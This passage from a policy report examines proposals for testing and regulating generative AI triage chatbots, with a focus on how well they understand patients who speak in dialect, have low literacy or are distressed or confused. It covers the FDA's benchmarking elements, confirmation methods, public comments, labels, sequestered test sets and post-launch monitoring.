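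Measuring sensitivity to emergencies separately in each style reveals the problem, a fall from 96% to 80%. Sensitivity should have its own margin, narrower than the one for overall accuracy. The maker should also report false alarms, because a tool that called every case an emergency would have perfect sensitivity. Schmidgall and colleagues reported errors in urgency separately in 256 scenarios designed to provoke mistakes. Training raised their model's overall safety score from 0.36 to 0.67 out of 1, but the model still recommended too little urgency in 33 of the scenarios.

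Measuring sensitivity precisely takes many emergencies. With a 2-point margin and 5% of pairs disagreeing, the maker would need 1,314. If one message in ten is an emergency, finding that many would take about 13,000 unselected messages, so it makes more sense to select for emergencies.

A tool that recognises all of 300 emergencies described in dialect could still have a true miss rate of about 1%, because a tool with that miss rate would recognise all 300 about one time in 20 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a miss rate of 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 emergencies without a miss. If only 30 of the 300 cases were emergencies, a perfect score would be compatible with a miss rate as high as 9.5%.

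## What has been proposed to close the gaps, and what are the objections?

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper describes an evaluation of generative devices that would include their performance across dialects, accents and literacy levels, according to a summary by Innolitics. In the texts described so far, no other regulator comes as close to asking for this testing, but the paper is not guidance and is not binding. Innolitics's list of what the evaluation would cover also does not include patients' emotional register or cognitive state.

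Researchers and advocacy groups have also proposed changes such as licensing AI the way states license doctors. The objections mostly concern cost, delay and the difficulty of sorting patients by how they talk. Many of the proposals could go ahead without new legislation.

### How the FDA might rate a device's risk

The FDA suggests rating each function of a device on two scales. The first is how independently the function acts, from giving information, to directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how much harm could result if someone relied on a wrong output.

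Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy would rate low on both scales. Advising a patient with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department would rate high, even though the software only gives advice. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating, because the FDA would judge what the advice amounts to in practice.

Other ideas in the paper are also relevant to a triage chatbot. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering whether software for patients carries more risk than software for professionals, because patients may be less able to judge whether an answer is reliable. The FDA also recognises that a conversation can begin with general information and gradually turn into instructions. The woman with chest pressure might start by asking whether spicy food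 causes heartburn and end up being advised to take an antacid and lie down.

A higher rating would mean the maker needs more evidence. But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA doesn't say how much scrutiny each part of the grid would bring, or how the grid relates to the existing device classes. The next part of the approach, rather than the two scales, determines whose words the evidence has to include.

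### The ten benchmarking elements

The FDA calls its approach "competency-based" because it borrows from how medicine assesses doctors. A device would first go through benchmarking, a large number of standardised tests that involve no patients. The maker would test the finished product, not the language model underneath. That matters for communication style because a product's instructions, follow-up questions and speech recogniser can all change how well it interprets what people say.

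The first two columns of the table summarise the ten elements as Innolitics lists them. The third applies each one to communication style.

| Element | What it would test | Where style could matter |
|---|---|---|
| S.1 Recognising emergencies | Timely escalation, without too much reassurance or alarm | Patients who play down symptoms |
| S.2 Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation, without refusing too often | Patients who plead or get angry |
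| S.3 Uncertainty | Admitting doubt and deferring to a clinician | Accounts too vague to interpret |
| E.1 Clinical knowledge | Guidelines, drug interactions, special populations | Little |
| E.2 Gathering information | Follow-up questions, and not settling on a diagnosis too early | Patients who leave out facts |
| E.3 Numbers | Doses, units and implausible values | Misheard or misremembered readings |
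| E.4 Communication and comprehension | Health literacy, empathy, coercive language, users' over-reliance on the software | Replies a patient can't use |
| R.1 Robustness | Repeated runs, paraphrases, the order of information, long conversations | The same facts in different words |
| R.2 Subgroup performance | Demographic groups, dialects, accents and literacy levels | Dialect and literacy, by name |
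| A.1 Acting as an agent | Safe planning, and human checks before irreversible steps | Little |

E.4 mostly concerns the device's replies. It could catch a chatbot that tells a patient with little schooling to seek "emergent evaluation". But a good score would show only that the reply looks suitable, for instance because it uses short sentences and common words. So the maker would still need a usability test.

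R.1 includes a test very close to paired rewording, which compares a device's answers to paraphrases of the same message. This test would probably reveal the sensitivity to small edits described earlier. However, a maker could write every paraphrase in standard English. "I've had chest pressure for forty minutes" and "My chest has felt tight for the last forty minutes" differ in wording but not in dialect.

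A tool can also be consistent without being accurate. If it always reads "I got sugar" as a remark about food, it will give the same wrong answer every time and appear very robust. To catch that error, the maker has to check the tool's answers against correct ones, using messages that dialect speakers might really send.

R.2 would fill that gap by measuring how well the device performs for each group. It is the most important of the ten elements for this subject because it would replace the phrase "other relevant confounding factors" in the 2025 draft guidance with named traits, so reviewers would no longer have to think of dialect themselves.

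Emotional register and cognitive state appear only indirectly. E.4 covers empathy in the device's replies to distressed patients, but not whether it can still recognise a heart attack when the patient is distressed. "Emotional manipulation", in S.2, seems to refer to users pushing the device beyond its limits. Innolitics's list doesn't mention dementia, delirium or aphasia. Ruttenberg (2026), an autism advocate, similarly objects in *The FDA Is Asking the Public How to Regulate AI Medical Devices* that the FDA never mentions neurodivergent users.

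A maker could still test its AI with patients who minimise their symptoms under S.1 and with forgetful patients under E.2. The simplest remedy would be for the FDA to add both traits to R.2 in any future guidance. The discussion paper gets no grade on the scale used for other texts, because the FDA says the paper does not communicate even proposed expectations.

### Five ways to confirm the results

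The second stage is clinical confirmation, which checks whether benchmark results hold up in realistic use. The FDA describes five approaches and says not every device would need a prospective study.

| Approach | What happens | What it could reveal about style |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes real inputs from past patients | How it handles real wording, if someone labels the style |
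| Shadow deployment | The device runs in a working clinic, but nobody uses its answers | Problems with wordings that no tester thought to write |
| Standardized patients | Trained actors talk to the device | How it handles scripted confusion or minimising |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the device's answers to real cases | Whether the advice fits what the patient meant |
| Prospective study | Researchers follow patients as they use the device | Whether patients understood the advice and acted on it |

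Shadow deployment looks especially useful for testing how a tool handles dialect. A hospital in Alabama, for example, could run a triage tool in the background for a month while nurses handled every message as usual. Reviewers could then examine the messages where the nurse and the tool disagreed. No patient would receive bad advice from the tool, and the messages would contain the regional words local patients use.

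The choice of comparison could hide a device's trouble with dialect, though. For answers with no single correct version, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", as Innolitics quotes it. If a typical clinician from outside the South misunderstood 10% of messages in Southern dialect, a device that did the same would match that clinician and pass. A panel that included clinicians who know the dialect would set a higher standard.

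According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the FDA also asks whether it should sometimes compare a device with the care patients would get without it, which could be a delayed appointment or no care at all. The answer affects how regulators should treat a device that works worse for some groups but still helps them.

### What the comments asked for

The FDA took comments until October 19, 2026. It received more than 500, with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. They came from patients, providers and device companies, reports Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

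The best documented comment on testing methods is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business federation, supports the two risk scales but does not want the FDA to treat software as riskier simply because patients use it. It argues that a tool that collects information for a later appointment is much safer than one that recommends changing a medicine immediately. The distinction is reasonable, but it depends on someone noticing the software's mistake before the appointment, and a clinician who reads only the summary may not notice it.

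The Chamber also wants makers to test their systems on specific tasks, such as gathering relevant information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care. It objects to broad claims of "competency" because they could imply that software has human-like abilities. It thinks an evaluation should identify where a system performs reliably and where it doesn't. A maker can hardly do that for a chatbot without testing it on different kinds of patients, so the FDA could use the Chamber's own principle to make a good argument for subgroup tests.

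Provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance because the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own products, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). This is mostly right for communication style. Only the maker can test a product before anyone buys it, and a small clinic could not write thousands of messages in dialect. But a hospital knows better than the maker how its own patients talk, so it could supply examples.

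ATA Action, which lobbies for telehealth, also called for makers to be accountable. Pennic (2026), in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, reports that the group asked for joint federal and state "sandboxes", in which companies try out products under supervision. A sandbox could be a good place to collect evidence on dialect, but only if its rules require companies to record dialect. The AMA, which represents doctors, called for oversight based on risk.

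None of these positions mentions dialect or literacy. They would affect testing for either one mainly by determining who has to produce the evidence and when.

*Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports conflicting positions from earlier consultations. In 2024 the consumer group Public Citizen asked the FDA for new monitoring requirements specific to generative devices. The device industry's association, AdvaMed, argued that the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology said that the agency's pathways needed updating.

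The FDA's 2025 request for comments on real-world performance drew more than 100 responses. Patients wanted stronger reporting after launch, while device companies opposed new requirements, according to MedTech Dive. The American Hospital Association suggested easier clearance for makers that submit detailed monitoring plans, 24x7 reports. The CTA, which represents consumer technology companies, wanted the FDA to try existing oversight first but accepted that rules designed for physical devices would need meaningful changes.

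### Licensing AI as states license doctors

The FDA's approach draws on proposals to license clinical AI. David Blumenthal, a former head of the federal health IT office, and Bakul Patel, a former head of digital health at the FDA, argued in 2024 that regulators should treat generative AI more like a clinician than a device. It would have to be trained in an agreed body of knowledge, pass exams, work under supervision and be reassessed regularly. Innolitics reports that the FDA's paper cites a newer article by Blumenthal and Patel and a licensure framework that Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published in *JAMA* in 2026.

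Examiners test a doctor on a sample of tasks and infer that the doctor can handle others. The same approach is attractive for chatbots because their makers can't test every message a patient might send.

The inference is weaker for AI, however. A doctor who doesn't know what "sugar" means will usually notice and ask, but a language model may misread the phrase and give a confident answer. A widely used chatbot also repeats the same mistake with far more patients than one doctor sees.

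Doctors' exams are not a good model for testing style either. Until 2020, most graduates of American medical schools had to take a national exam in which actors played patients and graded the candidates' communication. The organisers suspended it during the pandemic and ended it in 2021, leaving written exams and the judgement of medical schools. An AI licence based on written questions would repeat the weakness of tests that present every case in clinical English. To avoid this, the licence would need a section with patients who speak dialect, play down symptoms or lose track of the question.

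### Describing who is in the data

Other proposals would make it easier to see whom a product was built for. STANDING Together, an international project led from Birmingham in England, published 29 recommendations on health datasets in December 2024 after consulting more than 350 people. It recommends, for example, that organisations creating datasets explain which groups the data include, how they defined those groups, and who is missing and why.

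Under the other recommendations, people who use the data to build or test AI should identify in advance the groups their product might put at risk of harm, then measure and report its performance for each. The choice of groups depends on the product, so the maker of a triage chatbot could include dialect speakers or patients with low literacy, while the maker of X-ray software could leave them out.

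This approach sensibly avoids one fixed list for every device. Its weakness is that datasets rarely record communication style, so an honest description might only list dialect as unknown. Makers would still know not to assume that the data cover it. The recommendations are voluntary, but regulators could easily refer to them in guidance.

### Labels that list tested languages and reading levels

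A label could pass some of this information on to buyers. Public Citizen asked in 2024 for detailed information for patients and professionals who use generative devices. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance includes an example model card, and the agency could add lines on language to it. For an invented triage chatbot they might read like this:

| Line on the label | Entry |
|---|---|
| Languages tested | American English |
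| Dialects tested | Southern English: recognised 279 of 300 emergencies. Standard English: 288 of 300 |
| Patients with low health literacy | Recognised 270 of 300 emergencies |
| Reading level of replies | Sixth grade |
| Not tested | Spanish, slurred speech, dementia |

The last line is probably the most useful. It would take the maker almost no effort to write, and a hospital with many stroke patients would know to ask for more evidence. It would also reduce the advantage makers now gain by not looking for a problem, because anyone reading it could see that a test was missing.

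The label would be much less useful to patients at home, who are unlikely to read it before asking for help. Buyers could also easily misunderstand the reading level, which describes the chatbot's replies and doesn't show whether the chatbot understands patients who read at that level.

A maker might also treat the label as a substitute for fixing the problem. A regulator could reduce that risk by requiring the maker to explain, before relying on a warning, why it couldn't improve performance, as the EU's device law already does.

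### A shared test set that makers can't see

If each maker writes its own test, buyers can't compare the results, and a maker can choose easy messages. A shared test set would solve both problems, but only if developers can't train on it. A published test may end up in a language model's training data. According to Innolitics, the FDA warns that public benchmarks can be contaminated in this way, become too easy, or fail to represent real patients.

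The alternative is a sequestered test set. An independent organisation would keep the test messages secret, run each product on them and return only the scores. The FDA asks whether qualified third parties could hold such datasets, carry out parts of the testing or supply expert judges. According to Wilson Sonsini, the agency mentions two existing programmes as possible models, one that accredits testing laboratories and one that qualifies tools for evaluating devices.

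The organisation would also have to limit how many times a maker could submit a product. An unsafe product with a 2.5% chance of passing by luck on each attempt would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts, if each used new cases (1 − 0.975²⁰). Reusing the same cases would not solve this, because a maker could learn from its scores which changes helped.

Industry groups are wary of outside testers. AdvaMed prefers consensus standards to new third-party evaluation frameworks, and the Chamber wants industry as well as the FDA to help develop evaluation standards. Their concern is reasonable, because an outside laboratory would add a fee, a wait and another organisation with access to confidential products. But a standard specifies how to test and leaves the maker to choose the test messages. The two approaches could be combined, with a standard defining the patient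 groups and a laboratory holding the test messages.

Even if kept secret, a shared test would suit common products such as symptom checkers better than specialised ones such as an insulin app, which needs test messages about doses and blood sugar. The organisation would probably have to start with one widely used type of product.

### Monitoring by language after launch

The FDA describes three kinds of monitoring after a product goes on sale. The maker could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after any change to the model, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, or watch for changes in the patients and in the device's performance.

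Repeating the benchmarks would work well when an outside company updates its language model. If the original benchmark included messages in dialect, the maker could rerun those messages within hours and find out whether the new model was worse at understanding them.

Reviewing real conversations works only if the sample includes enough of the kind being checked. If clinicians check 200 random messages a month and 5% of all messages are in dialect, they would see about ten dialect messages. If the software mishandled one in ten dialect messages, the month's sample would have a 35% chance of containing no such error (0.9¹⁰). Deliberately including 100 dialect messages among the 200 would raise the expected number of these errors from one to ten without any extra reviewing.

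To do that, the maker has to identify which messages are in dialect. Language is easy to record, because software can tell Spanish from English. For dialect, the maker could sample by region, ask users an optional question or search for known regional words. Each method would miss some dialect speakers, but the sample only has to contain more dialect than a random sample would.

The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the monitoring. They could read every conversation, which no team of clinicians could do. But a monitor built on a similar model might misread "sugar" in the same way and fail to flag the error, so clinicians would need to check the monitor on messages in each style.

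### How much evidence should wait until after launch?

The most consequential idea in the FDA's paper may be that the agency could accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for stronger monitoring. Innolitics, which has argued for this since 2024, says that a study before launch tests only one version of a product in one group of patients, and that its cost can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Monitoring covers whatever version people are using and can find failures nobody predicted. Innolitics works for companies seeking FDA authorisation, so it would benefit from a lighter process, but its argument about products that change is strong.

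The trade is risky for communication style because the patients whom a test leaves out are the most likely to receive bad advice after launch. Patients often won't realise that the advice was wrong, so complaints would miss many of these cases.

The best way to divide testing between the periods before and after launch depends on how much work each test takes. A paired rewording test involves no patients, so there is little reason to postpone it. Recruiting several hundred people with dementia before launch would be much slower, and monitoring with extra safeguards, such as passing any confused conversation to a nurse, might reasonably replace part of that work.

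### Cost, delay and the harm of withholding a useful tool

Companies argue more generally that extra requirements would delay products that help patients. The Chamber warns that a framework that is too strict or too lax could delay access, discourage investment and cause the United States to lose its lead in medical AI.

The cost of testing style in text is modest. The eight-style test described earlier needs two clinicians to check 5,600 rewordings, which would take them about 187 hours in total and cost roughly $37,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. If 20 makers shared the messages, each would pay less than $2,000 for the checking. Testing voice costs more because a maker has to find and record speakers, and people with severe dysarthria or aphasia may tire quickly. Cost is therefore a much stronger objection to requiring large studies of every group than to requiring a rewording test.

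The objection is harder to answer when a product passes for some patients and fails for others. The triage tool in the earlier example caught 97% of heart attacks in standard English and 77% in dialect. Suppose that, without it, dialect speakers would recognise 60% of their own heart attacks as emergencies. Keeping the tool off the market until it worked equally well for everyone would leave both dialect speakers and other patients worse off.

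But if dialect speakers would otherwise have called a nurse who recognised 90%, the tool would make them worse off, even though it might still help patients who use standard English. Whether a gap is tolerable depends on what the tool replaces, so the FDA is right to ask about comparing devices with the care patients would otherwise get. Given the results of the Oxford study described earlier, makers can't assume that a chatbot improves on what people would otherwise do.

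Regulators can require a test without banning every product that shows a gap. Once the maker knows about the gap, it can add a follow-up question, send certain patients to a nurse or limit what the software decides by itself.

### Categories, privacy and stereotypes

A reasonable objection to testing by communication style is that there are no agreed categories. Dialects have no sharp boundaries, and the health literacy scales described earlier measure different things.

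A shared test set would largely avoid this problem, because it would define each category by example. Every maker's system would be tested on the same 700 messages from people who don't know medical terms, whatever the group was called. Regulators have also accepted imperfect categories. The FDA's draft asks for results by race and ethnicity, whose boundaries are no clearer than those of many dialects.

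Privacy is a more serious problem for monitoring than for testing before launch. Monitoring uses real conversations, which reveal patients' illnesses, whereas a test can use messages that actors or volunteers write for it. A recording can also identify the speaker even without the name. US health privacy rules list voice prints among the identifiers that an organisation must remove under the simplest method of anonymising data.

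AdvaMed wants the government to relax those rules for AI development. It proposes adding the development of AI models to the definition of "health care operations", for which hospitals can use records without asking each patient. That would make it easier to study real speech, but patients would have less control over their recordings. A maker could avoid much of the problem by having reviewers work inside the hospital, label the style of each message and report only totals, such as 14 errors in 200 dialect messages.

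Sorting people by how they talk can also reinforce stereotypes. Having speakers of each dialect write and check the messages would limit that danger in the test. A device might use style labels to infer a patient's race and change its advice, but a maker can prevent that by keeping the labels out of the product. Testers need the labels to count errors on dialect messages, but a device doesn't need them to recognise a heart attack.

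Declining to test wouldn't prevent a model from reacting to dialect. It would only prevent the maker from finding out.

### Will stronger models make the tests unnecessary?

Some of the problem will probably disappear without regulation. By the time the FDA finished a rule on typos or simple regional vocabulary, the leading models might handle both almost perfectly.

However, better models are unlikely to remove every effect of style, and products may keep running on small or old models because they are cheap. A rule therefore shouldn't assume that the problem is permanent or that it will soon disappear.

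Testing can settle the matter product by product. If a new model understands dialect as well as standard English, its maker can show this at little cost using existing messages. The FDA could also review the requirement every few years and drop any style that products no longer fail on. That would answer most of this objection without relying on a forecast.

### Which proposals need new law?

The FDA says its paper does not address whether the agency's existing legal powers cover the ideas in it. Some lawyers doubt that the agency has authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. The table gives the most likely position for each proposal.

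| Proposal | New act of Congress? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Results by dialect and literacy for one new type of device | No | The FDA can set special controls when it grants a De Novo request |
| The same results for every AI device that reads patients' words | Probably not, but it would need a new regulation | Guidance can't bind makers |
| Less evidence before sale and more after it | Not for modest changes | The law already lets the FDA take later controls into account when it decides how much data it needs |
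| A licence for AI to practise medicine | Yes, and probably changes to state law | States license clinicians, and the FDA authorises devices |
| STANDING Together | No | Following it is voluntary |
| Labels on devices the FDA reviews | No | The FDA already regulates device labels |
| Labels on decision support that Congress exempted | Yes, for the FDA to require them | It is not a device under the law |
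| A shared, sequestered test set | Not if it is voluntary | The FDA already runs programmes for accredited laboratories and evaluation tools |
| Monitoring by language | Not for some higher-risk devices | The FDA can already order makers to study certain devices after sale |

One of the larger changes, letting AI earn a general licence and then take on new tasks, would probably require legislation. From 2017 to 2022, the FDA piloted a scheme that would have judged software companies partly on their general quality and given trusted ones a faster route to market. When it ended the pilot, it concluded that a new approach of this kind would require legislation.

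A useful change could be simpler in the EU, where the AI Act lets the European Commission amend Annex IV, the list of what a technical file must contain, to keep up with technical progress. The Commission could try to add accuracy by dialect or literacy to that list for software that reads patients' words. Parliament or the Council could block the amendment, and it would do little for medical devices if lawmakers removed them from the act's direct requirements.

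American makers may not get formal policy for a long time. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but key guidance took years more. In the meantime the agency made policy through individual decisions, accepting the first predetermined change control plans in 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them. It could do the same for communication style by requiring test results broken down by dialect, literacy, emotional register and cognitive state for the first patient-facing chatbot that goes through De Novo review.
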